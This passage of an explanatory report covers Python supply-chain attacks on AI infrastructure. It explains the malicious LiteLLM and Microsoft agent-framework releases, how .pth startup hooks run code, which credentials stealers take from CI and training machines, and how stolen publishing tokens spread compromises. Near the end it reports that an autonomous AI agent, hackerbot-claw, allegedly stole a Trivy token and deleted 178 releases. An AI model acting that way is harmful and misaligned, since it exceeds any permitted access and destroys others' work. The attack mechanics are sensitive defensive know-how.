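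PEP 708 needed support from PyPI, at least one other index and pip before it could become final. PyPI added its part in 2024, but pip and uv did not add theirs. In April 2026 Paul Moore, who was responsible for deciding on the proposal, rejected it for lack of adoption. In *Proposal*, Moore (2026) argued that the unused standard was holding up other work on dependency confusion, since people could answer any new idea by asking why nobody had implemented PEP 708.

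The feature was little used, according to figures that a PyPI administrator posted in the same discussion. Of 880 alternate locations that project owners had entered on PyPI, 813 pointed to source-code repositories and only 13 to another package index. One user had entered seven of those 13, and most of the other six were broken links.

Some participants regretted the loss of PEP 708. One objected that it would have protected people by default, whereas index priority leaves every user to configure their own machine. The same participant described a deadlock in which neither installers that read the data nor indexes that supplied it would gain anything until the other did its part. Another considered adding the data to Nvidia's package index to break the deadlock. Moore replied that these steps had been possible for three years and that the obstacle was a lack of interest, not a technical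 fault.

Protection therefore still depends on the installer. uv uses index priority by default. Pipenv, another Python installer, used to let users search several indexes without specifying which package came from which. According to PyPA's *Package Indexes*, its developers dropped this for security reasons and now have users name an index for each package. Moore described index priority as planned for pip, but it is not among the highlights in the pip 26.2 *Announcement* (2026). Even if pip offers it as an option, the default may stay the same. In the discussion of his draft, *PEP 766*, Sarahan reported that a colleague had demonstrated uv's behaviour in pip, but that both thought the change too disruptive to succeed.

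### Malicious releases and version ranges

Installing from the right index does not help if the genuine package has been compromised. An attacker with the project's publishing token only has to upload a malicious release whose version number satisfies users' requirements.

In the tunekit and datashelf example, the requirements allow a malicious release of every package. The table covers the case where each malicious release keeps the dependencies of the genuine one and so causes no conflicts.

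| Package | Versions the requirements accept | Installed before the attack | Malicious release a fresh install would take | Other packages that bring it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tunekit | 2.0 or later | 2.1 | 2.2 | none |
| datashelf | any | 5.2 | 5.3 | none |
| hubwire | 1.4 or later, but below 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | tunekit, datashelf |
| logleaf | 3.0 or later, but below 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 | tunekit |
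| binpress | 0.9 or later | 1.1 | 1.2 | datashelf |
| tinyclock | 1.0 or later | 1.7 | 1.8 | hubwire, logleaf, tunekit, datashelf |

The upper limits on hubwire and logleaf give no real protection. Package requirements are public, so an attacker can see that datashelf accepts hubwire only below 2.0 and number the malicious release 1.7. PyPI allows this even though hubwire 2.0 already exists, because developers often release fixes for older versions. Requiring an exact version would keep the malicious release out, but library developers usually avoid this because two libraries that required different versions of hubwire could not be installed together.

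The last column shows why an attacker might prefer an obscure package to a famous one. A malicious tinyclock would reach people who install any of four other packages, while a malicious binpress would reach only people who install binpress itself or datashelf. The developers of tunekit and datashelf did not choose tinyclock directly, so they may not be watching its releases.

Machines that already have the packages are safer than clean CI runners. Even upgrading tunekit leaves tinyclock at 1.7 by default, because pip upgrades a dependency only if the installed version no longer meets the requirements. The optional "eager" strategy upgrades all dependencies and would install the malicious 1.8.

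Since version 26.2, pip may also use a saved list of a package's releases for up to ten minutes, the period that PyPI recommends. A machine with a recent list would not see a new malicious release until the list expires. A new runner normally has no saved list, so the delay gives little protection to the machines most likely to install the release.

### LiteLLM as an indirect dependency

LiteLLM is not a training library, but it can end up on a training machine if another package there requires it. In the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?*, about the March 2026 attack, the original poster warned that people could have LiteLLM because other packages depend on it.

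An AI framework can list LiteLLM as a required dependency, which is installed for everyone who installs the framework, or in an "extra", an optional group of dependencies installed only for users who ask for it. This can change between versions, so knowing which framework a job uses is not enough to tell whether LiteLLM was installed with it. pip can report everything it would install without installing it. This is useful before an attack but is not a completely safe way to investigate one, because pip may run a package's build code while resolving dependencies.

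The malicious releases were 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. After PyPI removed them, a fresh installation took the clean 1.82.6, but a machine that already had 1.82.8 kept it. An ordinary upgrade would not have replaced it, because 1.82.8 was higher than any version left on PyPI. A participant in the forum thread suggested publishing the clean code again as 1.82.9 so that affected users could upgrade. Version ranges that had allowed the malicious releases would also have allowed 1.82.9.

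### How many installations took the malicious LiteLLM releases

A short calculation reproduces PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were taking the latest version. If D is the number of malicious downloads, r the normal number of installations per minute and t the number of minutes the releases were available, then:

share of installations affected = D ÷ (r × t)

PyPI counted about 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes. At its normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, LiteLLM would have had about 258,400 in that time. The downloads were about 46% of this total, which is within that range.

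The result depends heavily on the normal download rate. PyPI based its figure on 15 to 20 million installations a week. Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing product, gives a higher rate of over 95 million downloads a month in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

| Normal rate | Installations per minute | Expected in 152 minutes | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million a week | 1,488 | 226,000 | 53% |
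| PyPI's rounded rate | 1,700 | 258,000 | 46% |
| 20 million a week | 1,984 | 302,000 | 39% |
| 95 million in 30 days | 2,199 | 334,000 | 36% |

All four rows assume that installations are spread evenly across the week. The attack was on Tuesday 24 March, and automated builds are probably more frequent on working days than at weekends. If LiteLLM was installed at one and a half times PyPI's average rate that day, the share falls to 31%.

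The length of the attack is less doubtful. PyPI, which hosted the files, gives a figure of 152 minutes. This fits the download count much better than the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's statement, repeated by Mozilla.ai, that the malicious version was available for less than an hour. At PyPI's normal rate, an hour would have brought only 102,000 installations of all versions together, fewer than the malicious releases had on their own.

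PyPI described these installations as unpinned, meaning that they did not specify an exact version. However, the calculation estimates only how many installations received the new releases. The unpinned share could be higher, because some of the other installations may also have been unpinned but had a version range that ended before 1.82.7, or used a company's copy of PyPI that had not yet updated. A large share of LiteLLM's users were letting the installer choose a version that nobody in their organisation had looked at.

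As with `huggingface-cli`, the download count includes repeated CI jobs and services that copy PyPI, so it doesn't equal the number of victims. Copying could explain only a small part of 119,000 downloads in two and a half hours, so it matters much less here than for an unknown package with a few hundred downloads.

Some downloads would also have done no damage because the machine held no useful keys. But a single download can affect many machines. If a team built a container image during the attack and started a training job from it on 200 machines, PyPI would have counted one download, while the malicious package reached all 200.

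## When a malicious package runs its code

A malicious package does no harm until some of its code runs. When the code runs affects which secrets it can reach and which precautions work.

| When the code runs | What triggers it | What a user might notice | A precaution that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | An installer builds a source distribution, sometimes only to read its list of dependencies | A slower installation and a message about building | Uninstalling the package before using it |
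| Import | A program or another package imports the module | Usually nothing | Installing only wheels |
| Startup | Any Python program starts in the same environment | Extra Python processes, even while running unrelated programs | Installing only wheels, or never importing the package |
| Function call | A program uses the feature that contains the code | Nothing until then | Checking that the package installs and imports normally |

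### Building, importing and calling

A package's build program runs with the permissions of the user who started the installer. pip creates a temporary environment for the build, but this only separates the build's packages from the user's, so the build program can still read the user's files and environment variables. Telling pip to accept only wheels avoids the build, but installation then fails for any package without a suitable wheel.

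Python runs a module's top-level code when a program first imports it. The user's script does not have to name the malicious package, because another package can import it. In the earlier example, the script imports tunekit, which may import hubwire, which may in turn import tinyclock.

In May 2026, a malicious release of `mistralai`, a package for using Mistral's models, ran its code when imported. LiteLLM told its users that its own software could not trigger the malware because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never imports the package. Anyone whose own application imported the malicious release was still at risk.

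Code inside a function runs only when a program calls that function. Suppose an attacker put a credential stealer in datashelf's function for uploading datasets. A developer could install and import datashelf on a test machine without seeing anything wrong. The stealer would first run in a job that uploads data, and that job would probably have a token with write access. The disadvantage for the attacker is that many users may never call the function.

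### How startup hooks work

When Python starts, it normally loads a module called `site`, which sets where Python looks for installed packages. According to *site* in the Python documentation, this module also reads the `.pth` files in the package folder, in alphabetical order. Most lines in these files name additional folders to search, but Python executes any line that begins with `import`. A single line can hold several statements, so it can contain a complete program.

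Python then tries to import a module called `sitecustomize`, which system administrators normally write to configure a machine. A malicious package can supply a file with that name. Singh (2026) reported in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that this malicious release, from October 2026, used both a `.pth` file and `sitecustomize`.

Installing only wheels does not help, because a wheel can contain either file. Python's `-S` option disables these hooks, but it also stops Python from finding installed packages in the usual way, so a training script started with it would normally fail to import PyTorch.

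### LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8

The two malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 differed mainly in what triggered their malicious code. The attacker uploaded 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) places the malicious code of 1.82.7 in `proxy_server.py`, part of the server that passes applications' requests to language models. Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added a startup hook, `litellm_init.pth`.

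| What happens after installation | Does 1.82.7's malware run? | Does 1.82.8's malware run? |
|---|---|---|
| No Python program starts | no | no |
| An unrelated Python script starts in the same environment | no | yes |
| A program imports LiteLLM but not its proxy | probably not | yes |
| The LiteLLM proxy starts | yes | yes |

Published accounts differ on what triggered the malware in litellm 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. PyPI stated that it "ran on install". According to OSV's security advisory for both releases, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), importing any module from the package triggered it. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, wrote that installing 1.82.8 was enough, but that 1.82.7 had to be imported.

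Unpacking a wheel doesn't run any of its code, so "on install" is not literally correct. The phrase is a reasonable approximation for 1.82.8, because the next Python program to start would trigger the malware, often within seconds. It is misleading for 1.82.7, which could sit unused on a machine indefinitely. The advisory's description is too narrow for 1.82.8, whose malware ran without an import, and probably too broad for 1.82.7, whose malicious code was in the proxy.

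If installing 1.82.8 was the last step in building a container image, the hook would first run when a training job started from that image. The job might have a cloud key and a hub token even if the build machine held no useful keys. Investigators who checked only the build machine would miss the theft.

Checking for the malware can also run it. LiteLLM and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) both suggested running `pip show litellm` to find the installed version. But pip is itself a Python program, so running it in an environment with 1.82.8 would trigger the hook again. Both also suggested searching for `litellm_init.pth` with an ordinary file-search command, which does not start Python.

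### Why training machines are exposed

A training job can start Python many times from one environment. PyTorch's launcher, for example, usually starts one training process for each graphics processor. A job on four machines with eight graphics processors each would have four launchers and 32 training processes, so a startup hook would run at least 36 times. Data-loading workers may add to this, although those created by copying a running process do not repeat Python's startup.

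The attacker does not need to know which libraries the training script imports. Each new process usually inherits the secrets in the job's environment variables. If evaluation and upload use the same Python environment, the hook runs again in those stages and can collect their credentials too.

### The bug that exposed version 1.82.8

The hook in 1.82.8 started a second Python process to steal data. That process ran the same hook as it started, so it launched another copy, which did the same. Each copy's main script also started another Python process to collect files, which triggered the hook too.

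The number of processes therefore grew much faster than it would in a single chain. If every process took equally long to start and none finished, successive rounds would add 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 processes. Each number is the sum of the previous two, and the total would reach about 11,000 after 18 rounds. Growth on a real machine is less regular because the machine slows down as it runs out of memory.

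FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* describes how LiteLLM version 1.82.8 reached the laptop of an engineer at the company, which sells AI research tools. The code editor Cursor started a plugin that depended on LiteLLM, and the package manager uv downloaded the new version six minutes after its upload. The engineer's own project accepted only LiteLLM versions below 1.77.3, but the plugin had a separate environment without that limit. The engineer saw about 11,000 processes on the laptop and forced it to restart 11 minutes after the download.

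The engineer investigated with the coding agent Claude Code, which at first attributed the processes to a harmless fault in its own tools but identified the malware about half an hour after the restart. The infected machine was a developer's laptop, not a training machine. FutureSearch reported minimal damage and no leak of user data, although the engineer had to treat the keys on the laptop as stolen.

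Trend Micro reported that the malware activated if it found an environment variable that marks a GitHub Actions runner. The malware also ran on the FutureSearch laptop, which was not such a runner, so this check did not confine it to CI.

Trend Micro also suggested that, without the bug, the stealer might have run unnoticed for days or weeks, but this is hard to judge. The same group also compromised `telnyx`, a general communications package, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes, though researchers were probably already watching for further attacks. The hook gave 1.82.8 a wider reach than 1.82.7, but it also caused the crash that led FutureSearch to report the release.

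### What remains after uninstalling

When pip uninstalls a package, it normally removes the files listed in the wheel. FutureSearch found `litellm_init.pth` on that list, so pip would remove the hook, but not files that the malware created after installation.

Outside CI, the LiteLLM malware tried to save a second program in the user's settings folder and register it as a Linux background service with the harmless-looking name "System Telemetry Service". According to Trend Micro, the service contacted the attacker's server about every 50 minutes and could download and run any program the attacker supplied. It would start again after a reboot, even if the user had uninstalled LiteLLM.

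On the FutureSearch laptop, this second program was an empty file because the restart had interrupted the malware while it was writing the file. The laptop was also a Mac, which does not use the Linux service system the malware relied on.

The malware could also spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on a cluster of machines. If it found a Kubernetes access token, it tried to start a container on every machine in the cluster, with full access to that machine's files, and install the same background service there. Deleting the original training container would not remove those services, and the machines might later run other people's jobs. FutureSearch checked its own cluster and found no sign that the malware had spread there.

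Removing a malicious package can also leave saved copies behind. On the FutureSearch laptop, uv had kept two copies of the hook in its cache. The engineer triggered the malicious package again by reopening Cursor while dealing with the incident. FutureSearch therefore advised users to clear the installer's cache as well as remove the package. Any container image that includes the package also needs to be replaced.

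Installing a clean version over a malicious one may leave malicious files behind. After the October attack, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum, told users to delete these files before reinstalling. Rebuilding the machine from a known clean image is more reliable than trying to find every file.

### Python's changes to startup files

Python's developers could not simply drop `.pth` files, because legitimate tools use them. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?* cites editable installs, which let developers change their own package without reinstalling it, and namespace packages, which let several packages share one top-level name. Both need only the `.pth` lines that add folders to Python's search path.

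Coverage.py, which measures how much of a program its tests run, needs to start measuring in each new Python process before the program itself runs. It uses a `.pth` file to do this. In the *PEP 829* forum discussion, a developer who ships such a file with Coverage.py wrote that an environment variable naming a module to load would work just as well.

The risk was known before the LiteLLM attack. Trend Micro cites two entries in Python's issue tracker. One led Python to ignore hidden `.pth` files. The other proposed stopping `.pth` files from running code at all and was still unresolved. One week after the attack, *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) proposed separating search paths from startup code.

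Under this proposal, `.pth` files would still list search paths, and a new kind of file, ending in `.start`, would list functions for Python to call at startup. For example, if `tinyclock.start` contained `tinyclock.setup:begin`, Python would import the `tinyclock.setup` module and call its `begin` function.

Python's Steering Council, which decides on changes to the language, accepted the proposal in April. Python 3.15, released on 9 October, includes it, according to the Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15* (2026). The old method will disappear gradually.

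| Python version | Code in `.pth` files | Functions in `.start` files |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 and earlier | runs | not supported |
| 3.15 to 3.17 | runs, unless there is a `.start` file with the same base name | run |
| 3.18 and 3.19 | Python ignores it silently | run |
| 3.20 | Python ignores it and gives a warning | run |

A hook like the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8 would therefore still work in Python 3.15, and Python would display a message about the outdated method only if the user had asked for detailed messages. Even after Python stops running code from `.pth` files, an attacker can use a `.start` file instead. When the Steering Council accepted the proposal, it asked Warsaw to acknowledge in the text that the proposal did not change the overall threat from malicious installed packages (*PEP 829*).

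`.start` files make startup code easier to find. A reviewer can see one in a wheel's list of contents and look up the function it names, instead of interpreting a long line of disguised code. One participant in the *PEP 829* discussion objected that this helps with auditing but does not make installing a package safer. Another doubted that it would help much with auditing either, since search paths are rarely useful in a published wheel and reviewers could already assume that any `.pth` file there runs code.

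Under the new design, Python reads all the startup files before it runs any of their code, so a future version could check which packages have permission to run code at startup. Warsaw left that check to a later proposal.

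## The credentials taken from build and training machines

A malicious package that runs on a build or training machine can usually read whatever the job can read. It often doesn't have to break any protection to steal a model-hub token, because it can read the token from the same place a legitimate upload script does. The damage depends on which credentials the job had, what each one gives access to, and how long a stolen copy keeps working.

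### Where a job keeps its credentials

The lifetimes in this table are typical defaults, and organisations can change many of them.

| Where the code finds the credential | Typical scope | Typical lifetime of a copy | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Whatever the owner gave the key, often a whole account | Until someone revokes it | Use the cloud, model hub, tracker or model provider as the owner |
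| Credential files | Often everything the user can reach | Months, or until someone revokes it | Read private code, replace container images, publish packages |
| Other processes | Secrets that the developer meant for another program | Depends on the secret | Reach services that the infected program never used |
| Kubernetes service account | One workload's permissions in one cluster | About an hour in newer clusters, often longer; some older tokens never expire | Read the cluster's secrets or start containers, if the account has permission |
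| Cloud metadata service | The role attached to the machine | An hour to a day | Read or replace stored data, and use other services the role covers |
| CI identity service | One workflow, and the cloud roles that trust it | Minutes for the identity token, usually about an hour for the cloud access | Enter the cloud account without a stored key |

Environment variables are the easiest to search, since their names show what they hold. In November 2026 attackers compromised agent-framework, a Microsoft package for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz, reports that their stealer kept variables whose names contained words such as TOKEN, SECRET or KEY. The stealer also looked for `HF_`, the prefix of Hugging Face's variables, so it would have taken the `HF_TOKEN` from the fine-tuning job in the opening example.

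Azure's command-line tool, Git, Docker and Hugging Face's library can all save a login in a credential file so that people don't have to enter it again. Many developers also keep keys in a project file called `.env`. A stolen Git login may open an employer's private code, and a stolen Docker login may let a thief replace the container image that later training jobs start from. Laptops usually hold more of these files than training containers, because a container has only the files somebody put into it.

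On Linux, a program can also read the environment variables of other processes that run under the same user account. If a developer gives a secret to only one step of a job, a stealer still running in the background when that step starts can copy it. With administrator rights, malware can also read other programs' memory. Datadog Security Labs found that malicious versions of the GitHub Actions components for Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, copied the memory of the process that runs a CI job. That memory can hold the job's secrets in full, including values that GitHub blanks out in logs.

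Kubernetes gives each container an identity called a service account, and normally places a token for it in a file inside the container. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the LiteLLM malware used these tokens to read secrets from every part of the cluster. This works only if the account has permission to read those secrets, which an ordinary training script doesn't need. A launcher that starts other containers needs much broader permissions, so its token is more useful to an attacker.

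### Credentials that a machine can request

The remaining two places store no key. They use workload identity, in which a job authenticates itself and receives short-lived credentials.

A cloud metadata service is an address that programs can reach only from inside a cloud machine. It provides information about the machine and temporary credentials for the role an administrator has attached to the machine. Azure calls this arrangement a managed identity. A program needs no password to get the credentials, because running on the machine is treated as proof that it is authorized. CloudSEK, a threat-intelligence company, notes that the stealer in the LiteLLM campaign needed no exploit to read cloud keys this way.

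CI systems work differently, because the job often runs outside the cloud account it needs. On GitHub the exchange has four steps:

1. The workflow file gives a job permission to request an identity token.
2. A program in the job requests one, and GitHub returns a signed statement naming the repository and workflow.
3. The program sends the statement to the cloud provider, which checks the signature and looks for a rule that trusts this workflow.
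4. If there is one, the provider returns temporary credentials.

The permission applies to the whole job, so a malicious package can make the same request as a deployment script in that job. The cloud provider cannot tell the two requests apart.

Attackers can also use temporary access to steal longer-lasting credentials. In May 2026 attackers used a stolen publishing token to upload three malicious versions of `durabletask`, a general-purpose Microsoft package for long-running workflows. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* describes code in the stealer written specifically for Amazon's secret-storage services, where organisations keep passwords and keys for other systems. An attacker with an hour's access to such a store can copy a database password that works for years.

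### The compromise of Microsoft's agent-framework

The agent-framework attack combined nearly all of these methods. Developers use the package to write applications in which a language model takes actions, rather than to train or serve models, though some may train models on the same machines.

On 17 November an attacker uploaded version 1.26.1 to PyPI, and 33 minutes later version 1.26.2. Both ran the stealer through a startup hook, and both still required the genuine 1.26.0 of the framework's core package. Markovic (2026) points out in *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* that the framework therefore kept working as usual.

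| | 1.26.1 | 1.26.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Upload time (UTC) | 20:35 | 21:08 |
| Startup hook | `agent_framework_meta.pth` | `af_runtime_diag.pth` |
| Other processes searched | up to 300 | up to 300 |
| Credential files copied | up to 60 | up to 80 |
| Requests for Azure managed-identity tokens | yes | yes |
| Requests for Azure DevOps identity tokens | yes | yes |
| Requests for GitHub identity tokens | no | yes |

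The files the stealer copied included saved logins for Azure, Git, Docker, pip and npm, as well as Hugging Face tokens. A training job's hub token was therefore at risk both in the job's environment and in the file where Hugging Face's tools save a login. The stealer also requested managed-identity tokens for 12 Azure services, including file storage, the container registry, the machine-learning service and Key Vault, Azure's secret store.

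The credentials the malware could reach depended on the machine. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* lists the main cases. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's CI system, the malware could reach the pipeline's own access token and its saved connections to other services. On GitHub, it could reach the identity token, but only in workflows with permission to request one. Azure machines with a managed identity were also exposed.

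According to Markovic, the security company StepSecurity cautioned that the code only attempts these requests and that nobody has confirmed that any token was issued. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports that researchers at JFrog found that the request to Azure DevOps was malformed and would not have worked. The pipeline's access token could still have leaked wherever a build step had it as an environment variable.

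The theft of stored credentials is better established, but it was probably small. The stealer sent the data it took to a free public service for inspecting web requests, and Read confirmed that the attacker's inbox there captured at most 50 submissions. That fits the package's modest use. At its usual rate of about 41,000 downloads a week, the package would have had roughly 180 downloads, across all versions, in the 45 minutes or so that the malicious versions were available. If the newest version made up the same share of downloads as it did for LiteLLM in March, about 85 of those were malicious.

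The 50 submissions may represent fewer than 50 victims, because one machine could submit again each time someone started Python on it, and some submissions may have come from researchers' test machines. But a single submission from a busy CI runner could contain working keys to several cloud accounts. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the attacker used any of the submitted keys.

How the attacker got in is also unknown. Version 1.26.1 did not appear in the project's public code and came only as a wheel, whereas Microsoft normally publishes a source distribution as well. Read takes this as a sign that someone built the release outside the normal process and uploaded it directly. Read has not linked it to the `durabletask` attack. Microsoft had not explained the breach by 22 November, according to KBY Technologies. PyPI had already quarantined 1.26.1 when 1.26.2 appeared, so blocking one release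 did not stop the attacker from publishing another.

### Is a build system itself a credential?

Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, concluded from the attack that replacing stored passwords and keys is an incomplete response because, as he told Markovic, a build system able to request new cloud tokens "is itself a credential". The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports SafeDep's narrower version of this point, that replacing stored secrets does nothing about tokens the machine has newly requested.

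If a team replaces every stored key after an attack but leaves the infected runner on, the malicious code can request another token from the metadata service and regain the same cloud access. The team also has to delete the runner and check the cloud's logs for anything the attacker did with the tokens, such as creating a new user.

But the ability to request tokens differs from a stored key, which a thief can carry away and use for months. That ability stays with the machine, and the thief can take only tokens already issued, which expire. Paulsen added that an attacker who can request new tokens does not need the stored keys, but this is true only while the attacker's code keeps running. On a GitHub-hosted runner, the code normally stops when the job ends because the next job gets a new machine, although that job may install the same malicious release again. On an organisation's own runner,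 or a cloud machine that stays up for weeks, the code can run much longer. So the argument is a good reason to guard build systems as carefully as keys, but not to go back to stored keys.

### An example: one training job, three credentials

Suppose a training job runs on a rented cloud machine from 08:00 on Monday to 04:00 on Tuesday. The machine has a role that can read the dataset and write the finished model to a storage bucket. The job also has a model-hub write token and an experiment-tracker key in its environment variables. The cloud's temporary credentials last six hours. One of the job's packages contains a stealer that keeps running in the background until the job ends.

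| Credential | What the thief gains | When the access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Storage role | Can copy the dataset and replace the model in the bucket | Tuesday 10:00 at the latest |
| Hub write token | Can read private repositories and change any model or dataset that the owner can change | When someone revokes the token |
| Tracker key | Can read the settings and results of past runs, download models saved with them, and add or delete records | When someone revokes the key |

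The time in the first row is the end of the job plus the lifetime of one credential. The stealer can keep requesting fresh credentials for the role until the job ends and the cloud deletes the machine at 04:00. A set issued just before then works for another six hours unless an administrator blocks it sooner.

If the stealer had sent the role's credentials only once, at 08:00 on Monday, they would have expired by 14:00 that day. Six hours would still be enough for a thief to copy a dataset of about 2.2 terabytes at 100 megabytes a second.

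If the developer finds out about the package a month later, the role's credentials will have expired weeks earlier. The hub token and the tracker key will probably still work, because deleting the training machine did not revoke them. The developer has to revoke both and find out whether the thief changed any files on the hub or in the bucket.

This role grants access only to storage. If it had also allowed the job to create cloud users or read a secret store, the thief could have used those six hours to obtain access that does not expire.

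### How much the LiteLLM campaign collected

The March attack on LiteLLM was part of a longer campaign by a criminal group called TeamPCP, which had compromised Trivy a few days earlier. Many projects run Trivy in CI, where it can read the same secrets as the rest of the job.

In August 2026 CloudSEK reported that the campaign had potentially exposed more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 CI pipelines. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* gives more exact figures from another company, Hudson Rock, which obtained an archive of 433,909 files and linked 118,829 of them (27%) to 2,488 corporate domains. Each of these files is a runner dump, which contains whatever the stealer collected from one CI run.

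CloudSEK's 434,000 "pipelines" are apparently the same files. The company told The Hacker News (2026) that the number refers to captured files and transmissions, not distinct pipelines. A pipeline that runs hourly can produce dozens of files in a few days. The linked files average 48 per domain, and CloudSEK lists 5,642 runs for the telecoms company Orange alone.

The number of domains is not a count of breached organisations either. Some listed companies may have lost nothing useful. CloudSEK's list, for example, has 2,242 runs for Volkswagen but no exposed secrets. A run can also be linked to the wrong company. In one case Hudson Rock examined, the email address of the person who changed the code pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the run belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. A secret in a file may also have expired or been replaced before anyone tried it.

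The list could also be too short, because Hudson Rock could not link the other 315,080 files to any company. Many of those files contain passwords and cloud keys whose owners may not know they were exposed.

CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) adds that the figures do not show that malicious code ran in every pipeline. This may be overcautious for the captured files, since a genuine runner dump is good evidence that a stealer ran on some machine, though not that anyone later used the dump's contents.

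Most of the material probably did not come from LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined 2,188 organisation records from the data and found that 2,085 of them (95%) show data being collected before 24 March, the day of the malicious LiteLLM releases. The earliest is from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. The other 103 organisations first appear on 24 March. Some of the 2,085 may also have installed LiteLLM later, so 103 is not a count of LiteLLM's victims. But InfoStealers cannot be right that the whole archive came from running LiteLLM.

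SOCRadar also counted organisations by the type of credential exposed:

| Credential | Organisations | Share of the 2,188 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed login tokens | 1,001 | 46% |
| Private keys | 481 | 22% |
| Amazon cloud keys | 321 | 15% |
| GitLab tokens | 309 | 14% |
| OpenAI keys | 157 | 7% |

Signed login tokens, the most common type, often expire quickly. Amazon cloud keys are more worrying because many work until someone revokes them. None of the 12 types listed is a hub token, but this doesn't show that the attackers got none. The list omits other stolen credentials that SOCRadar mentions, such as npm publishing tokens, and its smallest group has 50 organisations, so it may leave out less common types. The totals don't separate training jobs from other CI work.

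### Confirmed misuse of stolen credentials

In the clearest case of harm, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to get into a European Commission account on Amazon's cloud. The Hacker News reported that they took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. Trivy is general software, and nothing in that report connects the data to model training.

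Checkmarx, which makes security tools, confirmed that attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious files. Like Trivy, the affected software was for general use rather than specifically for training models.

Mercor comes closest to model training, because it recruits experts who produce training data for AI companies. It said the malicious LiteLLM releases had affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity. Its statement confirms harm to a supplier to AI developers, but not that anyone entered a training pipeline or changed a model.

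Microsoft (2026) also observed attackers on model-serving machines running LiteLLM gateways. The attackers collected secrets, copied database contents and installed cryptocurrency miners. The gateways hold keys for AI providers, which makes them an obvious target for key theft, but they do not train models.

Other attackers have used the access for extortion and destruction. MITRE's public catalogue of attack methods records that TeamPCP took secrets from cloud secret stores, deleted files on Kubernetes clusters and deployed ransomware. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) noted that a deadline extortionists had set for Cisco passed in early April with no data published. The two sides may have been negotiating privately.

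None of these confirmed cases involves a stolen hub token or a compromised training pipeline, and none shows misuse of a particular company's stolen AI-provider key. This may be partly because such misuse is hard to notice. A thief who downloads a private model with a valid read token looks much like its owner, and a few extra requests on a large AI bill may not attract attention. The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that such misuse hasn't happened, though it doesn't suggest that it has.

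The stolen data is still circulating. SOCRadar saw a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of the campaign's data for sale. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) lists cloud access tokens, SSH keys and Kubernetes secrets among the data taken from victims. According to The Hacker News, the FBI expects criminals to keep using the credentials long after the thefts and has told organisations to replace any that were accessible at the time.

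## How stolen build secrets lead to further compromised packages

Some of the secrets in a CI job let their holder publish software. An attacker who steals one can turn a single compromised package into several, in a loop with four steps:

1. A malicious release runs in a project's CI job.
2. It copies the project's publishing token and sends it to the attacker.
3. The attacker uses the token to upload a malicious release of that project's own package.
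4. Other projects' CI jobs install that release, which copies their tokens too.

Attackers can also steal publishing tokens from developers' computers, where they are often among the saved logins, and use them to compromise more packages. Two-factor authentication does not prevent this, because PyPI requires a second factor to log in but not to upload with a token. PyPI expects attackers to repeat the cycle for as long as it keeps producing credentials.

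### From Trivy to LiteLLM and Telnyx

The best-documented case began with the vulnerability scanner Trivy. None of the software that the attackers compromised in March 2026 was a training library.

| Date | What the attackers compromised | Kind of software | How they got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Trivy's GitHub repository | general | a misconfigured workflow |
| 19 March | Trivy 0.69.4 and two GitHub Actions components that run Trivy | general | credentials that Trivy's developers had failed to replace |
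| 20 March | 47 npm packages | general | stolen npm tokens |
| 23 March | Checkmarx's GitHub Actions components and editor extensions | general | credentials from the Trivy attack |
| 24 March | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | gateway to language models | a PyPI token that a malicious Trivy had copied |
| 27 March | Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | general | a stolen PyPI token |

*Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), a timeline from Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, reports that the attacker in the February breach stole a privileged access token from the project's GitHub workflows. The security company ARMO (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw. The exploited workflow used `pull_request_target`, a trigger that responds to changes proposed by outsiders but can give the resulting job access to the project's secrets. With the stolen token, the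 agent deleted all 178 of Trivy's releases on GitHub. It is unclear whether the people behind the agent also carried out the March attacks.

Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some that still worked. According to Trivy's advisory (GCVE, 2026), Aqua took a few days to replace the credentials and did not revoke them all at once. An attacker who still had one working token could have used it to copy the new secrets as Aqua created them.

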